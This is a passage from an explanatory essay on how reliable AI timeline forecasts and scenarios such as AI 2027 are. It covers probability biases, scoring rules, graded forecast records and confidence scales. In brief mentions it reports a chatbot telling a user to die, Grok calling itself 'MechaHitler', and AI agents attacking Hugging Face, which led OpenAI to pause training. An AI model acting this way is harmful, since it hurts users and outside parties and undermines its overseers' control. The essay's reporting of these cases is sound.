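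The narrower event therefore got more than three times the probability of the broader one, and the real inconsistency is probably larger. If the forecasters thought half of all possible suspensions would happen without an invasion of Poland, then 0.47% for both events together implies 0.94% for a suspension of any kind, nearly seven times the estimate they gave.

A cause seems to be especially persuasive if the reader wouldn't have thought of it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people how likely a 30% fall in American oil consumption was, with or without mentioning a dramatic rise in oil prices. The estimates were 0.36% when the price rise was mentioned and 0.22% when it wasn't, a smaller gap than in the Polish case. The researchers suggest that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning them adds less.

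People also make this error more often when the events seem connected. When students compared "Mr F. has had a heart attack" with "Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55", 58% thought the second more probable. Other students saw a version in which the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and the error rate fell to 29%. Scenario writers try to connect their events in this way, so that each helps to explain another.

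However, we can't tell from the Polish experiment which of the two estimates was wrong. The story may have made the second group overestimate the danger. Or the first group may have given too low a number because they forgot about Poland, and the story reminded the second group of a real risk. An AI scenario can likewise make readers overestimate a risk or remind them of a real one they had overlooked.

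### Objections to the experiments

One objection is that people handle numbers of cases better than probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found some evidence for this themselves. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. When another group was asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated the number of men over 55 before answering the combined question.

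The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies, according to Collins in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Collins is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's research programme but much less so to his attempt to overturn the earlier findings. In 2001, Ralph Hertwig, who shared Gigerenzer's view, tested the claim with Kahneman, and Barbara Mellers acted as referee. The conjunction fallacy survived in some of the frequency versions, and the two sides still disagreed about what that meant.

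Forecasters can use the frequency wording on their own estimates. A forecaster can imagine 100 futures that start from today, count those with superintelligence by 2030, and then count how many of *those* include the theft of a model. Counting this way makes it hard to put more futures in the second group than in the first.

Another objection is that people misread the shorter option. In the Linda problem, "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might seem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the popular answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of people still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. They also gave doctors a similar problem about symptoms, and the doctors broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time on average. When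 asked how they had read the question, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not assumed that the patient had only the one symptom.

Misreading may still explain some answers to the Linda problem, but it explains the Polish result poorly. The forecasters who estimated the chance of a suspension alone never saw the version with the invasion, so they had no particular reason to think the question excluded an invasion.

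Statistical training only partly protects people from this error. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements about Linda, only 36% committed the fallacy. But Tversky and Kahneman found that training made no difference when each person saw only one of the statements. People who read a published scenario likewise usually see only the detailed version, without the bare forecast beside it.

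### Unpacking an event into cases

In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation, *support theory*. Its main idea is that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

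s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Listing the cases that make up an event, or *unpacking* it, usually makes it seem more probable, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes others more vivid. When Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause, the average answer was 58%. Other students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for any other natural cause, which add up to 73%.

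People also give too little weight to whatever a list omits. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out several major reasons, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone's support for AGI before 2035 is 3 and their support for AGI later or never is 7, so they judge AGI before 2035 to be 30% likely. Describing three separate routes to early AGI could raise its support to 5.5. Describing four possible causes of delay could raise the support for "later or never" to 14.

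| What the person has just read | Support for before 2035 | Support for later or never | Judged probability of AGI before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither description | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Routes to early AGI | 5.5 | 7 | 44% |
| Causes of delay | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Both | 5.5 | 14 | 28% |

A person who reads both lists ends up almost back at their original estimate. This won't always happen, since one list may be better written or contain more real information. But forecasters have reason to spend as much effort imagining the outcomes they don't expect as the one they do.

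### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar effect when he asked political experts to imagine various ways that Canada might break up and that Japan's economy might develop. Econlib (2006) summarises these exercises, which come from his book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants sell this technique to businesses as a cure for overconfidence.

The experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes in Canada added up to about 100% before the exercise and, on average, 158% afterwards. Imagining an outcome in detail made it seem more likely, but the experts didn't lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate. The exercise also made their forecasts less accurate, because they raised the probabilities of things that didn't happen.

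The effect was strongest among specialists in the topic whom Tetlock calls foxes, people who draw on many ideas and don't trust any single theory. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar pattern in judgements about the past. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

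If a set of probabilities adds up to 158%, dividing each one by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% and turns a 40% probability into about 25%. But this only corrects the estimates if the exercise inflated every outcome by the same proportion. If it inflated the vivid outcomes more, they will still be too high and the dull ones too low.

Tetlock's result suggests that many AI forecasters might be more easily swayed by a good scenario than someone who dismisses the subject, because they are open-minded specialists who spend their working lives imagining how AGI might arrive. But someone who dismisses the subject would also be slow to notice if AGI were close, so the hedgehogs' advantage in this exercise isn't a reason to copy them in general.

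### How stories can move AI dates both ways

When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he hoped the scenario would make the team's "3-5 year timeline feel plausible" or get people to explain specifically why they disagreed. The first aim is reasonable if readers had wrongly assumed that there was no route to AGI in so short a time. But a coherent story would probably have made the timeline feel more plausible even if it gave readers no new evidence.

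Stories and arguments have limited power to persuade, as the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed. But they also heard objections, which a person reading a scenario alone may not. In a simple experiment on AI 2027, half the participants would read the scenario and half only its main forecast. Both groups would then estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2028. They should also estimate the chance that it takes until after 2040, to check whether their probabilities are consistent.

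Forecasts of late dates may have the same problem. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave much later dates for the full automation of labour than for high-level machine intelligence. Support theory may partly explain the gap, since only the respondents asked about full automation had just been thinking about the hardest jobs to automate.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining a story tend to favour outcomes that come from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. They underrate outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as the plan's failure. Someone who clearly pictures a route to AGI in 2028 may therefore underrate the many small things that could delay it. A sceptic can likewise underrate the chance of AGI by considering the obstacles on only one route to it.

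### Multiplying a list of obstacles

Imagine a sceptic who sees six obstacles to transformative AI by 2035: electricity, chips, training data, reliability on long tasks, research taste and regulation. The sceptic thinks developers have a 60% chance of overcoming each one in time, and so calculates

0.6^6 = 0.047, or about 5%.

It makes sense to try multiplying the probabilities, because people generally overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. But this particular calculation is flawed because of what it leaves out.

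First, developers may be able to get round an obstacle that they can't overcome. If they run out of text to train on, for example, they might train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Suppose they have a 40% chance of getting round any obstacle that they fail to overcome. Their chance of getting past each one is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 76%, and their chance of getting past all six is 0.76^6, or 19%.

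The obstacles are also connected. Plenty of investment would help with chips and electricity, and AI that was good at research could help with nearly everything on the list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that conditions are good, in which case developers get past each obstacle 95% of the time. In bad conditions, they do so 57% of the time. The average for each obstacle is still 76%, but the chance of getting past all six is now

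0.5 × 0.95^6 + 0.5 × 0.57^6 = 0.385.

Finally, some other kind of AI might not face the same obstacles. If it has a 15% chance of succeeding in time when the first approach fails, the total probability is 0.385 + 0.615 × 0.15, or about 48%.

| What the calculation includes | Chance of transformative AI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Six independent obstacles | 5% |
| Ways round them | 19% |
| Shared conditions | 38% |
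| A separate approach | 48% |

All these numbers are invented, so the 48% is no better founded than the 5%. A sceptic whose 60% already included the ways round each obstacle could fairly reject the first correction. The sceptic might also have left an obstacle off the list, but how much that would matter depends on how the obstacles are related. A seventh obstacle would cut the original 5% to 3%, but in the version with shared conditions it would only lower the 38% to 36%.

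### What detail is good for

Detailed scenarios can still be worth writing, because a vague forecast is more likely to be right but often less useful. Tversky and Kahneman compare two forecasts of inflation, one of 6% to 9% and one of 3% to 12%. The wider range is safer, but most people would learn more from the narrower one. On AXRP, Eli Lifland describes the same trade-off in AI 2027, where the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible given its level of detail.

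Adding detail can also expose a problem that is easy to miss in an outline. The AI 2027 team tried to write an ending in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months. Lifland says they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, because it needed geopolitical assumptions they didn't believe. A forecaster who had only written "governments slow down and solve the problem" might never have noticed this difficulty. There may still be a realistic path that the team didn't think of.

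Lifland's other reasons are more practical. He thought people talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen, and he wanted to give them something specific to disagree with or build on. This at least partly worked, since critics such as titotal and Max Harms have objected to particular parts of the forecast and the story. Lifland also says that a scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. That helps it get people's attention, but it can also lead them to think the scenario is more probable than it is.

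The best-known business example comes from the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led its scenario planning in the early 1970s, described the work in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Shell's managers expected oil supplies to keep growing smoothly. Wack's team thought the governments of oil-producing countries would soon have good reasons to limit production, since some were already earning more than they could usefully spend.

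Telling the managers this had little effect on what they did, so the planners wrote out what the smooth future would require: companies finding new oil at an extraordinary rate, producing countries letting their customers decide how fast to use up the oil, and no war or accident interrupting supplies. Wack compared this to needing three miracles at once. The managers' forecast had seemed safe partly because nobody had spelled out what it assumed. In October 1973, Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

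Wack was describing his own success, and one famous case can't show that scenarios usually improve decisions. He also meant scenarios less to predict than to change how managers understood their business, so that they would recognise a new situation and respond sooner. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* likewise treats scenario planning as an aid to planning and contrasts it with forecasting methods such as expert judgement and prediction markets. It finds all of them problematic for anticipating rare events.

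Detail had almost the opposite effect at Shell from the one it had in the Polish experiment. When the planners added detail to a forecast that the managers already believed, the forecast became less convincing. AI forecasters could do the same with their own favourite outcomes. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could list everything that has to go right by then, and someone who expects it in 2060 could list the obstacles that would have to persist for more than thirty years.

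If writing a scenario changes a forecaster's estimate, they should be able to say what they learned. Finding a route to the outcome that they had missed, or a contradiction in their earlier view, is a good reason to change the estimate. If they can say only that the outcome now seems easier to imagine, they should probably go back to their earlier number.

An improbable scenario can still be useful. An official who reads in AI 2027 that Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027 may decide that AI companies need better security. The probability of that exact theft hardly matters to the decision. The official needs to know how likely a serious theft is across all plausible futures, including those in which AGI doesn't arrive until 2040, and has to get that estimate from another source.

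## How reliability is measured, and the record so far

If an official asks several forecasters how likely a serious theft of AI models is, they will probably give different numbers. The obvious way to choose between the forecasters is to compare their past forecasts, but that requires a way to score probabilities.

### Scoring a probability

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use without *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance was perfectly calibrated but showed no discrimination. Another forecaster gave half of the events an 80% chance, and 40 of them happened. She gave the other half a 20% chance, and 10 of them happened. Her forecasts were just as well calibrated and much more informative.

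The two most common scoring rules reward both qualities. The *Brier score* of a forecast is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever did happen. Lower is better for both.

| Forecasts for the 100 events | Calibrated | Discriminates | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
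|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% for half, 20% for half | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 1% for the same halves | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The overconfident forecaster in the bottom row does better than someone who always guesses 50% on the Brier score, but worse on the logarithmic score. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

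Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. With the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is b but states p should expect a score of (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is lowest when p equals b.

If a forecaster gives a detailed scenario an 11% chance and it fails, the penalty under the Brier score is only 0.11², or 0.012. The failure need not mean the forecaster is bad, but such a small penalty is hardly evidence of skill, because a forecast of 1% would have scored even better. Scores are mainly useful for comparing people who answered the same questions.

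### What one quiet year proves

Suppose Ann gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date and Ben gives it 5%. As with AI 2027's date, non-arrival would favour Ben, the sceptic, by a ratio of only 1.6 (0.95 to 0.60), while arrival would favour Ann by 8 to 1. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should be 61% confident that Ben is the better forecaster if AGI doesn't arrive by the date, and 89% confident that Ann is if it does. It would take four or five independent deadlines passing without AGI to outweigh one arrival.

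In the quiet case, Ann's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.0025. His score is 64 times better, but the evidence favors him only by the same ratio of 1.6.

Waiting for AGI to arrive is therefore a slow way to test forecasters. A scenario like AI 2027 can be tested sooner because it includes many smaller predictions along the way.

### How AI 2027 has done

The most detailed grading is AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which assesses the group's own scenario. It compares how far each measure has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then, so a pace of 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It estimates the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

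| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters instead averaged by category, which lowered their own score to between 58% and 66%. They chose this method, reasonably, because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than other measures.

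The grade for time horizons also depends on which projection is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the story. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the team had published, which contained an error.

In August 2026, the team graded the scenario again and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The team had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench, and some old ones about computing power, so the result doesn't show that AI progress had caught up. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

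The August grading also found clear misses. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but the authors saw no sign of this. OpenBrain can also protect itself against organised crime and its own disgruntled employees by this time. The authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI meet that standard, since neither company is yet secure against current AI agents. Their largest numerical error was about public concern, which hadn't risen in the survey they used.

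Measuring pace doesn't account for misses like these. If AI advances at 80% of the speed described in AI 2027 but China never merges its projects, the world is in a different scenario rather than a delayed version of the same one, and the race that drives the later chapters may not happen.

The scenario also faces a harder test at the end of 2026. By then, a typical run of the original model that matches the story reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In November, the best models had a *50%* horizon of about 40 hours, and their 80% horizon must be shorter. The prediction will almost certainly fail by a wide margin.

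#### Authors as graders

The authors published their grades in a spreadsheet, and many went against them, so the grading was not simply self-serving. But vague predictions leave a lot to the grader's judgment. AI 2027 predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors left the grade open because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users encourage, and users had partly encouraged this.

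One of the numerical grades has a similar problem. AI's contribution to research got a pace of only 17%, mainly because the team revised its estimate of the starting point, as one of the graders explains in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. After METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in early 2025, the team lowered its estimate for that period. Its estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The low grade is evidence that the original estimate was wrong, but it is a poor measure of how fast AI's contribution has grown since.

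Naam, who has no stake in the scenario, is harsher. On his reading of OpenAI's internal data, AI 2027 overestimates the length of the real research tasks that AI can do by a large and growing margin.

In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, a friendly judge who helped write AI 2027, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but immediately listed exceptions. In 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy, both well before Kokotajlo expected. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted never came.

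### The tournament questions that have resolved

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a better test in one respect, because its organisers wrote the questions in advance and other people made the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and AI did better on all of them than most participants expected.

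| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

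These four results all followed from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

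The individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation either. This is partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, but they would miss a sudden acceleration.

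Some larger questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that almost everyone now underestimates AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compares forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

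His best evidence is from mathematics. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal acceptance of the proof could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would give him a poor Brier score of 0.86. The researchers' forecast is harder to score, because a median of 2054 doesn't show how much probability they gave to a solution in 2026.

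Todd's claims mostly match the original forecasts, but some details differ. He says that most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3 hours from the public, 3.4 from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. METR's measurement, published on May 8, was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast but not the other two. With more than seven months left in the year, those will very probably turn out too low as well.

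He also reports that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert had predicted 14% for 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The two scores may come from different versions of the test, whose problems change regularly. Both scores are far above the forecast, but a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that the set had only 15 problems. The experts expected AI to solve about two, and it solved five.

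The verdict on company leaders is the weakest part. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18. By that rule, a leader can be wrong by a factor of three and still count as only a little too optimistic. A researcher who expected something to take 18 months when it took six would be wrong by the same factor. The leaders' record also depends on whose claims one counts. Elon Musk, for example, claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades forecasts by named people, marks that claim as mostly false.

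Todd is also grading his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype, so the result vindicates him. But he is open about his misses, and says that both formal forecasts that fell outside his stated range predicted much too slow progress.

#### Records that point the other way

Not all forecasts about AI have been too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench. They expected the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's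 biggest problem, and only about 0.6% did.

Older records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 AI Impacts survey and found that, overall, the experts got the pace "just right". Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published an analysis of forecasts on Metaculus which found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications. Metaculus's own analysis found that its combined AI forecasts clearly beat naive guesses.

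Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores and, recently, AI companies' revenue. They have been much less consistent about AI's effects outside those companies. Todd notes that he and most others were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

### What frequent revision shows

Forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, though critics often treat a revision as an admission of failure. A revision suggests a flaw in the earlier forecast if someone could have predicted its direction beforehand.

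A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and is waiting for a report from METR. A strong report would move them to 55% and a weak one to 25%, and they think the two are equally likely. The average is 40%, so their forecast is consistent. If they thought a strong report was 80% likely, the average would be 49%, and their forecast today should be 49% too.

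This rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. A median date, by contrast, tends to move later as time passes without the event. In the invented distribution introduced earlier, the most likely year is 2029 and the median is the end of 2036. If 2027, 2028 and 2029 all pass without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves almost nine years later, to the autumn of 2045, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

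The forecast records of Kokotajlo and Lifland go back to 2018, and for the first several years their medians moved in the opposite direction to this drift. AI Futures Project reconstructed some of the earliest figures from other forecasts the two had made.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
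| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five moves in the same direction would happen only about one time in 16, so he was probably reacting too little to new evidence. His notes support this. In 2021, he was discounting short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and a year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

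Both men's medians then moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and the team subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Metaculus shows a similar pattern. Its AGI forecast moved decades closer over several years, and in 2025 it stood at around 2030. By mid-2026, the date for its stronger question was October 2032, about two years later if both figures refer to that question.

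Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign, but a forecaster can also revise too much. If every revision is justified, the squared changes in a probability, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For someone who starts at 40%, that is 0.24. Going from 40% to 60% and back six times adds up to 0.48 even before the final jump. One person might do this for good reasons, but a group that does it on many questions is reacting to noise. This test can't be applied to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians because it requires a series of probabilities for one fixed date.

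Zvi suspects that people made both errors in November. He thinks many of those who changed their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. He also worries that some of them have now overcorrected and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

### Why this record can't certify an arrival date

Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, since it hasn't arrived. Checking whether someone's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, to within ten percentage points, takes about 80 independent results. A forecaster who makes one such forecast a year, each about a different event ten years ahead, would need most of a century to collect them.

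The results that do exist are far from independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was sensible, but once the fast trend continued, he was too slow on several measures at once. Had it faded, he would have been too fast on them. If n results have an average correlation of c, they carry about as much information as

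n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, the tournament's four AI questions are worth about 1.2. Correlation also affects whole communities, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives.

People who forecast benchmarks accurately may not forecast AGI accurately. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI illustrates why with Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who could agree about next year's scores and still give dates for AGI that were decades apart, because they disagreed about how much can be inferred from the scores. In the 2022 tournament, too, the correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero.

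Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, they did significantly worse. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment disputes that AI has caught up and says superforecasters still lead on the institute's own test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

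#### Forecasts that change the date

Forecasts of AI can influence its development, unlike forecasts of an eclipse, because AI depends on people who read them. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law was therefore accurate partly because the industry worked to make it true.

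Warnings can also slow AI development. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, it stopped training its most capable models again after another incident, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. These were one company's decisions, and no model of time horizons or coding uplift could have predicted their dates.

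Short pauses in AI development have little effect on a forecast that spans decades, but they matter more when much of the probability lies within a year or two. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with 25 points of that in the last six months of the year. If every leading company stopped all work on AI for six months, those 25 points would move into 2028, leaving a 35% chance by the end of 2027. In practice, researchers would probably keep working on ideas during a pause in training, so the delay would be shorter than the pause.

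The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so a long pause would make them impossible to score rather than wrong. The forecasters are also trying to bring about a slowdown. They published proposals for pacing American AI development in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. If governments take their advice and AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, critics will say that the forecast failed, while supporters will say that the warning worked. The best evidence for settling that disagreement would be how closely progress had followed the forecast before the pause began.

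## How to state confidence in a scenario

Forecasters with no tested record on AGI can still give a probability and say how good the evidence behind it is. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often lack a tested record too, and both have official rules for stating their confidence.

### The climate and intelligence scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has separate scales for likelihood and confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how to use them. IPCC authors first judge the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) and how far experts agree on it (low, medium or high). They then use both judgments to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The levels have no percentages, and Mastrandrea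 and colleagues warn against reading them as probabilities.

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to explain how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
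|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
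| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

IPCC authors can also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but an IPCC author would call it only "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

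For AI forecasts, the more important difference is how the two systems treat weak evidence. IPCC authors normally give a probability only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and experts disagree, the authors describe both but give no probability. Under a strict reading of this rule, hardly anyone could publish a probability for AGI. Under ICD 203, an analyst can call an event likely while stating low confidence in that judgement. This suits AI better because governments have to make decisions before the evidence is good.

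ICD 203 prohibits analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the combination can be ambiguous. For example, "We have low confidence that AGI is likely by 2035" could mean that the forecasters doubt AGI will arrive by then, or that they expect it to but have only weak evidence. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "AGI is likely by 2035. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on a few years of trend data."

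A related rule from Mastrandrea and colleagues is that authors shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. A forecaster who says 50% only because they don't know makes this mistake.

ICD 203 also requires analysts to state their main assumptions and what would follow if those were wrong, to assess plausible alternatives, and to explain any change from their earlier published work. Where appropriate, they should identify signs that would change their judgement.

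Both systems have flaws. ICD 203 doesn't define its confidence levels, so two agencies can mean different things by "moderate confidence". National Intelligence University finds unexplained confidence language in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists a clearer distinction between its confidence and likelihood scales as one aim of the 2010 revision. Critics cited in *Confident, likely, or both* think the distinction is still unclear and that authors have applied it inconsistently.

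### How readers understand the words

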